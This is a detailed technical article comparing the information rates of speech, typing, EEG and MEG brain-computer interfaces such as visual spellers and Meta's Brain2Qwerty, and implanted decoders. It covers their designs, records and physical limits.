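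The estimate of 39 bits per second is three times the estimate of 13 bits per second for two reasons, one of which is pace. If English words average about 1.5 syllables, narration at 160 words per minute is 4 syllables per second, including pauses. The average of 6.63 syllables per second is about 1.7 times faster, partly because it excludes pauses.

The other reason is that the two figures assume different amounts of context. The 39-bit figure works out at 5.9 bits per syllable and the 13-bit figure at 3.3, a further factor of about 1.8. One bit per character assumes a listener who predicts what comes next from everything said so far, whereas Coupé and colleagues used at most one earlier syllable. For several of the languages they had only word-frequency lists, with no running text from which to calculate more. They acknowledge that a longer context would refine the estimate, and Zheng and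 Meister note that the true rate must be lower than 39. This arithmetic is rough, since it applies averages from 17 languages to English.

The figure of 39 bits per second measures the information in the syllables of continuous speech, taking into account how words are built but not the context of the sentence. The figure of 13 bits per second is closer to the rate at which the words give an attentive listener new information. Neither figure includes emphasis, emotion or the sound of the speaker's voice.

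Typing speeds in text bits should be compared with the 13 bits per second for speech, which is also in text bits. Comparing a fast typist's 10 bits per second with the 39 for speech makes speech look four times faster, but the actual speeds are 120 words per minute for typing and 160 for speech. If typing were counted by syllables, as Coupé and colleagues count speech, the same typist would score about 18 bits per second.

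### Copying and composing

Most of these measurements come from people copying or reading aloud text that someone else wrote. Copying makes comparisons between devices fair, because everyone enters similar text and nobody has to decide what to write, but people outside the laboratory usually compose their own messages.

In *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020) compared typing and dictation on a phone, both for composing sentences and for copying them. They showed 28 people sets of three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and asked for a short sentence that connected them. On a later day, the participants copied sentences from the first part, half of them their own. They typed some sentences and dictated others.

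| Seconds per sentence | Composing | Copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 29.2 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Dictating | 20.8 | 9.3 | 11.6 |

Composing a sentence took about 12 seconds longer than copying one by either method, so dictation's advantage over typing shrank from 45 percent less time to 29 percent less. Participants paused for 11 seconds on average before dictating an original sentence, then spoke it fairly quickly. They paused for only 5 seconds before typing one, but typing it took 8 seconds longer than typing a copied one, presumably because they were still working out the sentence.

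If keyboard typists slowed down in the same proportion, their average of 52 words per minute would fall to about 30, or 2.5 text bits per second. That estimate may be too low for everyday messages, since answering a friend is easier than inventing a sentence about a boy, a boat and a cat. Foley and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people composed at least as fast as they copied. Those studies focused on text entry speed rather than the total time per message, and they used an open-ended prompt, which may have led people to type familiar phrases from memory.

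## The fastest EEG interfaces and what their bit rates leave out

The fastest EEG interfaces are visual spellers. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Ming, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest average in live use, 473 bits per minute, or 7.9 bits per second. This rate measures target selection. Participants looked at whichever target the computer marked and wrote no text. If each target had been a letter, they would have produced about 14 words per minute after correcting their errors.

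### How a visual speller identifies a target

Ming and colleagues' basic layout shows 40 squares in five rows of eight. The squares brighten and dim in smooth waves, at frequencies from 8 to 15.8 cycles per second in steps of 0.2. A matching rhythm, called a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP), starts in the visual cortex about 140 milliseconds later and also contains multiples of the flicker frequency.

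A fast speller has too little time to tell the squares apart by frequency alone. In 0.3 seconds, a 10 Hz flicker completes 3 cycles and a 10.2 Hz flicker completes 3.06, so the two are almost identical. So designers also give each square its own phase, the point in the cycle where its flicker starts. Squares with neighbouring frequencies start about a sixth of a cycle apart, and the brain's response preserves that offset.

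The decoder has to learn what each user's responses look like. During calibration, the user looks at every target many times, and the decoder averages the recordings for each target into a template. Averaging cancels out much of the brain activity unrelated to the flicker. The decoder also learns how to weight the electrodes to make the responses to different targets as distinct as possible. When the user makes a selection, the decoder correlates the new recording with every template and picks the best match.

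Ming and colleagues added targets without adding squares by placing up to five small crosses inside each one. Forty squares with five crosses each give 200 targets. A user who looks at the right-hand cross sees most of the flicker in the left half of the visual field, which the right side of the brain processes, so the pattern of voltages across the scalp changes. To detect these small changes, the researchers used a 256-channel cap with 66 electrodes over the back of the head, where earlier spellers typically used nine.

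Other EEG spellers are much slower. P300 spellers usually need several rounds of flashes per letter. The first, from 1988, reached 12 bits per minute, according to *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, and a later layout let able-bodied users enter a little over four characters per minute. Motor-imagery spellers, which detect imagined movements, typically produce a few characters per minute. In one that Jain and colleagues describe, imagining a right-hand movement turns a pointer around a ring of six hexagons, and imagining a foot movement stops it at one of them.

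### A decade of records

The modern design dates from *High-speed spelling with a noninvasive brain-computer interface* (2015), which combined flicker frequency and phase to distinguish the 40 characters on a keyboard. Each character flickered for half a second, and users could select up to 60 per minute, as Asian Scientist's *Brain Wave Reader Spells 60 Characters A Minute* (2015) reported. Users averaged 267 bits per minute, or 4.45 bits per second. The best user reached 5.32 bits per second, the maximum for 40 targets at one selection per second, so that person made no errors.

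In 2018, *Enhancing Detection of SSVEPs for a High-Speed Brain Speller* reported a higher average of 325 bits per minute. Better decoding had shortened the flicker to 0.3 seconds, so each selection took 0.8 seconds in total, with about 90 percent accuracy. The example speller used earlier to explain the ITR has almost the same settings. *Optimizing SSVEP-Based BCI System towards Practical High-Speed Spelling* then described a speller with a variable flicker time, which ended each selection once the decoder's confidence was high enough. The average rose only slightly, to 330 bits per minute, although the peak was 420.

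In *Estimating and approaching maximum information rate of noninvasive visual brain-computer interface* (2023), Shi, Miao and colleagues replaced the steady waves with random changes in brightness, using a different sequence for each target. Eight users averaged 366 bits per minute. Ming and colleagues later reported 473 bits per minute. Newer systems are not always faster. A 2026 Tsinghua University speller that uses text as its stimulus averaged 235 bits per minute with 14 people.

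The table compares four of the records on cued tests. Its last column subtracts wrong selections from correct ones to account for deleting errors. The value for 2015 is an estimate from the bit rate.

| Year | Targets | Seconds per selection | Bits per minute | Net correct selections per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 | 1.0 | 267 | About 50 |
| 2018 | 40 | 0.8 | 325 | 60 |
| 2023 | 40 | 0.7–0.8 | 366 | 69 |
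| 2025 | 80–160 | 0.7–0.8 | 473 | 69 |

### More targets or more letters

The record bit rate rose by 29 percent between 2023 and 2025, but the whole gain came from larger menus, as the number of net correct selections per minute did not change. A correct choice among 160 targets counts as 7.3 bits and one among 40 counts as 5.3, but if the user is spelling, either choice adds one letter.

In the first stage of the 2025 experiment, 15 people looked at all 200 targets, and the researchers worked out afterwards how well the decoder would have done with fewer targets and shorter recordings. Ten of them came back for the live test, for which the researchers had chosen a smaller set of targets for each person. Six people used 80 targets, two used 120 and two used 160. For each selection, they had half a second to move their eyes to the next target, followed by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds of flicker. Accuracy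 ranged from 83 to 97 percent, with an average of about 92, and individual rates ranged from 425 to 551 bits per minute.

The first stage shows the cost of a larger menu. With 0.2 seconds of EEG and half a second for the eye movement, the results were:

| Targets | Accuracy | Bits per minute | Net correct selections per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 432 | 82 |
| 80 | 93% | 471 | 73 |
| 200 | 73% | About 410 | 40 |

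Forty targets would be better for writing, even though 80 gave the higher score. The dense cap did help with 40 targets; with the traditional nine electrodes, the best rate was 373 bits per minute, using 0.3 seconds of EEG. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the flicker lasted half a second and the researchers used only the beginning of each recording. In the live test, some participants could not shift their attention fast enough for a 0.2-second flicker.

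Extra targets could still be useful if they stood for whole words or common commands. Ming and colleagues did not test this. Their targets were numbered, and when the decoder selected one, its number appeared in a text box.

The problem is more obvious when targets are simulated. In *Modelling the brain response to arbitrary visual stimulation patterns* (2018), the decoder compared each recording with the flicker pattern the person had watched and with many patterns that were never on the screen. With 472,700 of these added patterns, the best user scored 474.5 bits per minute, slightly above the 2025 record. Each trial took two seconds including the pause, so this user made at most 30 selections per minute.

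### Cued and free spelling

The cue in the 2025 experiment was a cross that turned red, with a red frame around its square, so participants did not have to remember a word or search for a letter.

Removing the cue lowers the rate considerably. The 2018 speller fell from 325 bits per minute to 199 in free spelling, and Shi and colleagues found a similar drop, from 366 to 223. In their study, accuracy was 95 percent and the flicker lasted the same time in both conditions. But people needed longer to find the next character without a cue, so the researchers increased the gap between flickers from half a second to a full second. The longer gap reduced net output from 69 to about 42 characters per minute, or roughly 8 words per minute.

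Even in this "free" spelling, all eight participants typed the same 16-character phrase, which the researchers had given them, so they didn't have to compose anything. Composing would probably slow them further, as it can slow typists, but the effect might be smaller for slow spellers because they can plan ahead while they spell.

Free spelling is even harder for beginners. Seventeen people who had never used a BCI tried a keyboard with 28 flickering keys and a comparatively long 2.25 seconds per selection. Only nine exceeded 80 percent accuracy when selecting the keys in order. Eight of those nine then wrote their own responses to prompt words, and their average rate fell from 110 to 92 bits per minute.

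Two experienced users of the same keyboard also held a conversation through it for about 55 minutes. They made selections at around 100 bits per minute, but each wrote only about three words per minute, or about a quarter of a text bit per second, counting time spent reading the other's messages. The keyboard had no word prediction, which would probably have helped.

### Calibration, comfort and everyday use

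The record-setting participants were healthy adults aged 23 to 34 who sat in a laboratory with their chin on a rest, so their results provide little evidence of how well the system would work for older people or people with ALS. The live-test average does not seem to have been inflated by selection of the best performers, since the ten people who returned for that test had averaged 483 bits per minute in the first stage and the five who did not had averaged 488.

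Such a system takes time to set up. In the first stage, each participant looked at targets for an hour, not counting breaks. In a separate session, the live system needed another 17 to 36 minutes of calibration, depending on menu size, and a shorter test to choose the flicker time. A product would not need all of this, since much of the first stage served to compare designs, but the template method requires recordings from each user. EEG caps are also inconvenient. A public demonstration in 2025, described in NeurIPS's *Brain-Computer Interface Speller*, used electrodes with conductive gel and required calibration. The organizers also excluded anyone with a history of epilepsy.

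*A Hybrid Speller Design Using Eye Tracking and SSVEP Brain–Computer Interface* lists discomfort, tiredness and annoyance among the common effects of looking at dozens of flickering squares. Gentler displays can be slower. In a live selection task in *Beyond Flickering* (2026), replacing flicker with motion reduced the average rate from 36 to 20 bits per minute for targets that followed a code, and from 28 to 10 for targets with a steady rhythm.

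The fastest spellers are also designed for users who always want to select something. In daily life people look away, listen to someone or read what they have written, and a speller that cannot detect this will keep producing random letters. Nagel and Spüler consider the 2015 speller unsuitable for everyday use for this reason. They add that its users had only 280 milliseconds between seeing a result and the start of the next flicker, too little time to react to an error.

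Nagel and Spüler's speller makes a selection only when the EEG matches one target's pattern closely enough, so users can set their own pace. In the live test reported in *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection*, it averaged 123 bits per minute. When users were not trying to select anything, it made 0.075 false selections per minute, or about one every 13 minutes. Nagel and Spüler later ran the recordings through a better decoder, which raised the output to 35 correct letters per minute, or about 7 words. Participants selected the characters in a fixed order, so this figure doesn't include the time needed to compose text.

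Slow spellers can still be worth having. Jain and colleagues describe people with ALS who could no longer speak and used P300 spellers at home for more than a year. Patients and caregivers reported that the benefits outweighed the burden. For someone with no other way to communicate, reliability over months may matter more than a high bit rate in a two-hour session.

### What an eye tracker can do instead

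A camera can also detect where a person is looking. The crosses in the 2025 experiment were only about a centimetre from the centre of each square, so participants had to aim their gaze precisely. Most people who can do that could probably use an eye tracker.

Speed is little reason to prefer EEG to eye tracking. Shi and colleagues' participants typed a set phrase at 8 words per minute, which is similar to ordinary gaze typing and only about a third of the best speed with Dasher. Visual spellers and eye trackers also both have trouble distinguishing looking at a key from wanting to select it.

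Some spellers combine EEG with a camera. The hybrid design mentioned above uses both to choose among 48 targets that share only six flicker frequencies. It averaged 184 bits per minute with cues and 191 without. Six frequencies can supply at most 2.6 bits per selection, and choosing among 48 targets takes 5.6, so more than half of the information counted in the speller's ITR has to come from the camera.

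The case for EEG is stronger when someone cannot control their eyes well enough for a camera to track, as can happen in advanced ALS. However, poor eye control also rules out the fastest visual spellers. Some P300 spellers work without eye movements because the brain's response depends on attention as well as gaze. *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface* cites one that was about as fast as a standard P300 speller, but still far below the record bit rates.

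An interface that uses sound doesn't require the user to look at anything. *The ASME-speller* plays spoken letters in several streams of different pitch, one for each row of a keyboard, and the user listens for the right letter in the right stream. Ten people averaged 76 percent accuracy and 2.16 bits per minute, or more than a minute per letter. The 2025 record bit rate is more than 200 times higher, but most of that advantage depends on the user being able to look at the target.

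### How much information the EEG could carry

Shi and colleagues estimated how much information about a flickering light can reach the scalp. Ten people watched 160 random flicker sequences containing frequencies from 1 to 30 Hz, and the researchers repeated each sequence several times. They treated the average response to a sequence as signal and the variation around that average as noise. A standard formula then gives the information rate:

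bits per second = ∫ log₂[1 + SNR(f)] df

Here SNR(f) is the ratio of signal power to noise power at frequency f, and the integral adds the contributions of all frequencies. For example, if signal and noise were equally strong across a band 10 Hz wide, that band would contribute 10 bits per second.

The upper estimate was 63 bits per second, with a spread of 20 between people. A more conservative method, based on how well a simple linear model could reconstruct the flicker from the EEG, gave 25. Neither figure is a firm limit, because the formula assumes well-behaved noise that is independent of the signal, and the researchers combined the many electrodes into one signal, which may have discarded information. Moving patterns or natural images might also carry more information than changes in brightness.

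These rates cover only the time when the light is flickering, not the time a user needs to look at the next target. Shi and colleagues' best participant reached 50 bits per second, with 97 percent accuracy from a tenth of a second of EEG per choice. Adding half a second per choice for the eye movement reduces the rate to 8.3 bits per second. Ming and colleagues reported a higher average of 61 bits per second, using 0.04 seconds of EEG for each choice among 40 targets. With the eye movement included, this falls to about 4.5 bits per second, below the 7.2 that the same people's recordings gave with a longer sample and better accuracy.

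Eye movements would therefore limit a speller even if its decoder were perfect. With instant decoding, a user who took half a second to shift their gaze to each target could make at most 120 selections per minute, or 24 words. With the one second that Shi and colleagues allowed for uncued spelling, the maximum would be 60 selections per minute, or 12 words. A better recording could not raise these limits, though prediction could produce more words from the same number of selections.

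Using a different method, Nagel and Spüler had found the same gap between how fast a decoder can read a flickering target and how fast a user can select one. For each sixtieth of a second, their neural network judged whether the target had been black or white. It was right 75 percent of the time, which gave 701 bits per minute of information about the flicker. When they used the same method to select among 32 targets, the rate was only 183 bits per minute. Each selection took 1.5 seconds including the pause, so even perfect decoding would have given only 200.

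The best participant's EEG yielded more than three times as much information about the flicker as the worst participant's (1,262 versus 364 bits per minute), but the best participant's selection rate was only about 30 percent higher (200 versus 153 bits per minute).

From this, Nagel and Spüler predicted that visual spellers would never go far beyond 60 characters per minute. The later records slightly exceed that in cued tests, but uncued spelling remains below it. Nagel and Spüler also point out that in 1992 a person with ALS was already writing 10 to 12 words per minute at home, using a visual speller with implanted electrodes. Decoding has improved greatly since then, but visual spellers have not become much faster.

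One remaining way to speed up a speller is to make each selection produce more text. Engineers at Rutgers University have built a P300 speller called ChatBCI-Assist, in which a language model suggests words and phrases based on the conversation. Someone who wants water might choose "please pour me a glass of water" instead of spelling it out. 张 (2026) reports in a Chinese newspaper article, *无需逐字拼写*, that the system was nearly twice as fast as dictionary-based prediction when users spelled exact text, and nearly three times as fast when they could accept any phrase with the right meaning. P300 spellers are slow to begin with, so the system may still be slow in absolute terms. In the faster mode, users also give up some control over the wording.

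## Why scalp recordings carry so little of what a person intends

The fastest EEG spellers detect where a person is looking from the signal that flicker on the screen creates in the brain. When people have to generate the signal themselves, for example by imagining a movement, EEG interfaces usually transmit well under one bit per second. The signal from the cortex is weak, the skull blurs it, and muscles, eyes and unrelated brain activity add noise.

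### From neurons to the scalp

A single neuron's current is too weak to detect from outside the head. A scalp electrode registers the combined activity of very large numbers of neurons, and those that are active in step dominate the total. If a million equally strong neurons vary independently, their signals mostly cancel out, and the total is only about 1,000 times one neuron's signal because it grows with the square root of their number. If 10,000 of them (1 percent) act in step, they contribute 10,000 times one neuron's signal, ten times as much as all the rest. EEG therefore picks up rhythms that large patches of cortex share. Much of the detail of a word or a finger movement lies in which individual neurons fire, which the total obscures.

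Iivanainen, Mäkinen and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial sampling of MEG and EEG revisited*, express the voltage at a point on the scalp as a weighted sum:

voltage = Σ qᵢtᵢ

Each electrode measures the sum of qᵢtᵢ over all sources in the brain, where qᵢ is the strength of source i and tᵢ is the voltage that a source of unit strength in the same place would produce at that electrode. There are far more sources than electrodes, so many different patterns of brain activity give the same readings.

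The current from each source also spreads out on its way through the head, an effect called volume conduction. The skull conducts poorly and causes much of this blurring, so neighbouring electrodes record similar mixtures of signals. *Sampling theory for spatial field sensing* (2019) estimates that about 110 smooth patterns can reproduce 99 percent of the signal energy that any source in the brain produces on the scalp. The number is about 100 for conventional MEG and 300 for MEG with sensors directly on the scalp. The skull hardly affects magnetic fields, and MEG loses detail mainly because conventional sensors sit about 2 centimetres from the scalp. Newer sensors can sit within millimetres of it. EEG electrodes already touch the scalp, so engineers can't sharpen EEG by moving them closer.

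Signals from the eyes and facial muscles don't have to pass through the skull, so they can be much larger than those from the brain. MEG recordings in Csaky's thesis *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2023) show blinks as short, large spikes and the heartbeat as regular pulses. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain discarded every segment in which the voltage exceeded 100 microvolts. They lost about 7 to 11 percent of the segments, although the participant was only reading. Filters remove only some of the remaining interference, because muscle signals overlap with brain rhythms in frequency.

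### Shannon's limit on a noisy channel

Claude Shannon, who measured the entropy of English, also worked out how fast a noisy channel can carry information:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second, and B is the width of its frequency band in hertz. This is a simplified version of the formula that Shi and colleagues applied to flicker, and it assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio, S/N, is the same at every frequency.

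Suppose a person's intention affects the EEG across a band 30 Hz wide. The capacity would then depend on the signal-to-noise ratio as follows:

| S/N | Capacity in bits per second |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 104 |

These values are only illustrative, because the true ratio depends on the task and the person. Where noise is much stronger than the signal, capacity rises almost in proportion to S/N. Raising S/N from 0.1 to 10, roughly the advantage Jain and colleagues give for invasive sensors, multiplies capacity by 25. A wider band would also help if the signal filled it, but brain signals at the scalp weaken as frequency rises, so the extra frequencies add mostly noise.

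Repeating the signal doesn't increase the capacity. Averaging ten repetitions raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.1 to 1, but each message takes ten times as long. The capacity is then 30/10, or 3 bits per second, slightly less than before. P300 spellers repeat their flashes anyway because averaging is a simple way to make each selection reliable.

Real interfaces fall well short of the channel's capacity. To reach it, a person would have to spread each message over a long, precisely shaped signal, and people can't shape their brain activity that way.

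### More electrodes and stronger signals

For an array of sensors, the capacity is the sum over all the independent spatial patterns that the array can separate. *A Minimum Assumption Approach to MEG Sensor Array Design* (2023) gives the formula in bits per sample:

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + Pᵢ)

Pᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio of pattern i. A few electrodes can capture the broad, strong patterns. Additional electrodes mainly reveal finer ones, which the skull has weakened most. If the strongest pattern had a ratio of 1 and each later pattern had half the ratio of the one before, the first four would carry 62 bits per second in a 30 Hz band, and all the others combined would add only about 5.

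Estimates of how closely EEG electrodes should be spaced range from 5–8 millimetres to 5–6 centimetres, according to Iivanainen and colleagues. The closest spacing helps only if the finest patterns contain useful information above the noise. Dense caps do bring some benefit, as in the 2025 record speller.

Visual spellers avoid much of the problem by showing users a flicker whose start time, strength and frequencies the designer chooses, so the kind of response to look for is known in advance. Shi and colleagues found that a high-contrast flicker carried much more information than a low-contrast one, and that flicker above 30 Hz carried much less than slower flicker. Natural brain rhythms near 10 Hz also interfered with the response, so a stimulus with a broad range of frequencies worked better than one concentrated near 10 Hz. Designers have few of these options when users generate the signal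 themselves. The start of an intention may be unknown, the brain activity varies between attempts, and the user has only limited control over its strength.

### Cursors controlled by imagined movement

The usual way to control an EEG cursor without flicker is motor imagery. The parts of the cortex that control movement produce a rhythm of around ten cycles per second at rest. Imagining a movement of one hand weakens this rhythm on the opposite side of the brain, and the decoder converts the difference between the two sides into cursor movement. But the rhythm also rises and falls by itself, so the decoder needs some time to detect a deliberate change.

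*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a public EEG benchmark in which the accuracy of identifying which of four movements a person was imagining was 43.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Each choice conveys 0.11 bits by the information transfer rate (ITR) formula. If a choice took four seconds, the rate would be less than 2 bits per minute.

Cursor experiments give similarly low rates. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou, 2026) reviews earlier work, including an EEG cursor with a throughput of 0.18 bits per second and a cheap single-electrode system that used blinks as clicks, with a throughput of about 0.12. At 0.18 bits per second, it takes about 17 seconds to reach a target seven times its own width away, a movement with a difficulty of 3 bits. A headset that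 used flickering targets reached 0.82 bits per second.

Pino and colleagues compared a mouse with Brainfingers, a commercial headband with six electrodes across the forehead. The 48 participants had no disabilities and had never used a BCI. They calibrated the headband for about ten minutes, trained for about an hour and practised the easiest tasks, then came back a week later for the test. In the test, they clicked one circular target after another, first with two targets side by side and then with eight in a ring. The targets became smaller and farther apart as the test went on.

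| Task | Headband, bits per second | Mouse, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets side by side | 0.35 | 6.03 |
| Eight targets in a ring | 0.43 | 5.17 |

The mouse was 12 to 17 times faster than the headband. Participants had much more experience with the mouse, so practice with the headband would probably narrow the gap. But the study included only people who had successfully completed the practice session, so the headband may be slower on average for people in general.

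Users controlled the headband largely with their faces, so its 0.43 bits per second is not an EEG rate. They clicked by tensing the jaw, moved the pointer up and down by tensing or relaxing the forehead, and moved it sideways by glancing. The electrodes produce one combined signal from muscles, eyes and brain, which the manufacturer's software separates into control channels. Pino and colleagues recorded only the pointer's path, so their data can't show how much the brain contributed. Muscle and eye activity interferes with EEG decoding, but it is useful for control because it is stronger and easier to produce on purpose than an EEG signal.

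### Brain2Qwerty version 1

The best results from signals that people produce without a flickering stimulus come from Brain2Qwerty, a research system that Meta and its partners developed to decode typing. For the first version, Lévy and colleagues recorded 35 skilled typists in Spain, 20 with EEG and 20 with MEG (five did both), for about an hour each. The typists read a sentence one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory. They couldn't see the letters they typed or correct mistakes.

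The system used half a second of brain signal around each key press. One neural network estimated which key the person had pressed, and a second revised the estimates using the rest of the sentence. A small language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia then corrected the text. The researchers also tried much simpler classifiers that used the signal at a single moment.

| Measure | EEG | MEG |
|---|---|---|
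| Left or right hand, simple classifier | 64% correct | 74% correct |
| Which key, simple classifier | 16% correct | 22% correct |
| Character error rate, full system | 67% | 32% |
| Character error rate, best participant | 61% | 19% |
| Character error rate, worst participant | 71% | 45% |

The simple EEG classifier barely beat chance, since always guessing the most common key would have been right 14 percent of the time. The best EEG participant had a higher error rate than the worst MEG participant. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, the version later published in *Nature Neuroscience* gives slightly lower average error rates of 65 percent for EEG and 29 percent for MEG.

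The comparison between EEG and MEG isn't perfectly controlled, since the EEG cap had 61 usable channels and the MEG scanner 306, and most participants used only one of the two devices. Still, switching from EEGNet, a standard neural network for brain signals, to Brain2Qwerty cut the error rate by a factor of 2.25 for MEG but only 1.14 for EEG. With an hour of data per person, the weak EEG signal seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the choice of decoder.

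Participants moved their fingers throughout, and the system relied mainly on that movement. When it chose the wrong letter, the letter tended to be close to the right key. People who are completely paralysed can't provide recordings of real typing, and no one has yet shown that the method works with imagined typing.

Participants typed about 152 characters, or 30 words, per minute, but this is the speed of their fingers. The decoder needed the exact time of every key press and could produce text only after the sentence was complete. The keyboard had already recorded the text, with typing errors in about 4 percent of keystrokes.

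### Brain2Qwerty version 2

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) presents the second version, which used only MEG. Nine healthy volunteers each spent ten hours in the scanner and together typed about 22,000 English sentences. The average word error rate was 39 percent, which Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports as 61 percent word accuracy. The best participant reached 78 percent word accuracy, and about half of that person's sentences had at most one wrong word.

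Version 2 finds the characters in a continuous recording, so it no longer needs the time of each keypress. It groups the characters into words and passes the result to a large language model that Meta fine-tuned on the brain data. Meta says the system can decode in real time, but The Decoder reports that it does not yet do so. The Next Web notes in *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) that the scanner fills a room.

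Meta compares the 61 percent word accuracy with 8 percent for other non-invasive methods. The 8 percent matches an earlier experiment with functional MRI, which tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, so a better decoder does not explain all of the difference. With the simpler language model from version 1, word accuracy on the new MEG data was 57 percent, and without any language model it was 45 percent.

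The large language model increased the number of correct words but got slightly more letters wrong. The character error rate was 31 percent with the large model, 28 percent with no language model and 26 percent with the simpler model. When the brain signal was unclear, the large model sometimes produced a fluent sentence that the participant had not typed. For one participant who had typed "cars are not allowed on this road", it produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". A user who couldn't see or correct the output might not know that such a message had been sent.

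### What more data could do for EEG

Brain2Qwerty's accuracy improved log-linearly with the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data improved accuracy by roughly the same amount. *Text Without Typing*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the character error rate before language-model correction as roughly 50 percent with 20 hours of recordings and 25 percent with 90, a drop of between 11 and 12 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the error rate would reach zero at about 400 hours, so the improvement has to slow down at some point, though the measurements do not show where.

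The hours of recordings came from all nine participants. The median participant's word error rate was 66.5 percent when the system trained only on that person's recordings and 47.8 percent when it trained on everyone's. A large shared dataset might therefore reduce the time each new user spends on calibration, although the experiment did not test the system on people whose recordings were not in its training data.

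Zhang and colleagues suggest that more data could partially close the gap with implants, which get fewer than 2 percent of words wrong when decoding typing. The improvement with more data was seen in MEG and may not hold at the same rate for EEG. More data helps a decoder recognize the signal and get closer to the channel's capacity, but it doesn't raise that capacity, because it can't recover information lost to noise in a particular recording.

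However, EEG decoders can probably improve. Marquardt and colleagues cite an experiment with 175 hours of EEG from one person reading aloud. The decoder picked the right speech segment out of 512 in 48.5 percent of cases, and accuracy rose log-linearly with the amount of data. With only about three hours, accuracy fell almost to the level of earlier studies. Reading aloud moves the jaw and face, so muscle signals may have helped the decoder. Version 1 of Brain2Qwerty had less than an hour of EEG per person, so EEG could probably do better than its 65 to 67 percent error rate on that task. Recording ten hours of EEG per person during the same typing task would test this more directly.

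### Listening, reading and inner speech

Many other experiments decode words that people hear or read. The brain's response to each word begins at a known time, and researchers can collect thousands of examples an hour. But these decoders identify what a person saw or heard, which is easier than identifying what they want to say.

Apparent success can also come from clues outside the brain signal. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (2025) used EEG and MEG from 723 people and reported that the right word was among the top ten of 250 candidates up to 37 percent of the time. Its decoder took three seconds of recording from the start of each word and processed all the words in a sentence together. Since most words last less than a second, the recordings for neighbouring words overlapped. A neural network could match the overlapping parts to infer how long each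 word lasted, then rule out words that are usually longer or shorter.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, tested how well a decoder could do from word timing alone by replacing MEG recordings with artificial signals that contained no brain activity. Accuracy on the 50 most common words was 22.0 percent with artificial signals and 22.3 percent with real MEG. When they decoded each word separately, which removed the timing clue, accuracy was 5.8 percent with artificial signals and 9.5 percent with real MEG. They note that decoders that aren't told where words begin, such as version 2 of Brain2Qwerty, don't have this problem.

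Removing the clue also led to a better decoder. The person listened to words from a vocabulary of only 92. With five recordings of each word and a language model, the word error rate was 36.6 percent on a set of 100 sentences useful to patients. With a single recording of each word, it was 65.6 percent.

The silent-reading experiment by Marquardt and colleagues is one of the largest for EEG. One person read about 240,000 words of fiction over 49 hours, one word at a time, wearing a cap with 19 dry electrodes. The font, size and colour changed at random so that the decoder couldn't just learn what each word looked like. The decoder's predictions were reliably better than chance, even for rare words, and improved log-linearly with more data. Removing the electrodes nearest the visual areas cut the word-level gain by about a third, so part of the signal probably came from seeing the words. The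 results establish that EEG contains some information about individual words, but decoding it is still far from a usable way to write.

*Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (Mao, Mørup and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder tested on people reading *The Little Prince* in Chinese. It first identified the chapter, then chose the right sentence 20 percent of the time. Without the first step, it almost never found the sentence. Based on the reported chance levels, a random guess within the correct chapter would be right about one time in ten, so most of the success came from identifying the chapter. Slow changes in the recording could have helped identify the chapter if participants read each one in one stretch. On everyday phrases, the decoder found the right sentence only 0.9 percent of the time.

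Inner speech, the closest of these tasks to communicating by thought, gives the weakest results. Csaky collected many repetitions from a few participants with both EEG and MEG and describes the decoding results as mostly negative. In a later report of this work, which Marquardt and colleagues summarize, decoders had 30 to 40 percent accuracy in identifying which of five words a person was silently reading, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the person only imagined saying the words, accuracy was close to chance with both EEG and MEG. Implants have decoded imagined sentences, so the brain produces usable signals during inner speech, but non-invasive recordings have not yet captured them well.

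Collecting more data will be harder for inner speech than for typing or reading. If people think freely and report their thoughts afterwards, researchers don't know exactly when each word occurred. If researchers cue people what to think and when, the brain's response to the cue gets mixed up with the thought in the recording. Marquardt and colleagues add that repeating cued words for hours is boring, and that researchers can't tell from the recordings whether a participant has stopped doing the task.

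## Implanted decoders for handwriting, typing and speech

People with electrodes in or on the motor cortex have written about 20 words per minute by attempting to move their hands, and up to 78 by attempting to speak. The fastest EEG spellers reach 8 to 14 words per minute. Natural speech, at around 160 words per minute, is still twice as fast as the fastest implanted systems, which got about a quarter of their words wrong.

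### Movement signals after paralysis

A spinal cord injury or brainstem stroke interrupts the path from the motor cortex to the muscles, but when the person tries to move, neurons in the cortex still fire in patterns that depend on the intended movement. ALS also kills some neurons in the cortex itself, though enough survived in the trial participants described below for decoding to work.

Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021), in *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, tested how much of this activity remained in T5, a BrainGate participant who also took part in the cursor experiments. A spinal injury had left him able only to twitch his hands. He tried to write each of 31 characters 27 times, as if holding a pen, while 192 electrodes recorded from the hand area of his motor cortex. A simple classifier identified 94.1 percent of the characters correctly. The researchers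 also reconstructed the path of the imaginary pen, which traced recognizable letters. Krishna Shenoy, one of the researchers, says in Stanford's *Brain implants turn imagined handwriting into text on a screen* that the big surprise was how active the area remained so many years after the injury.

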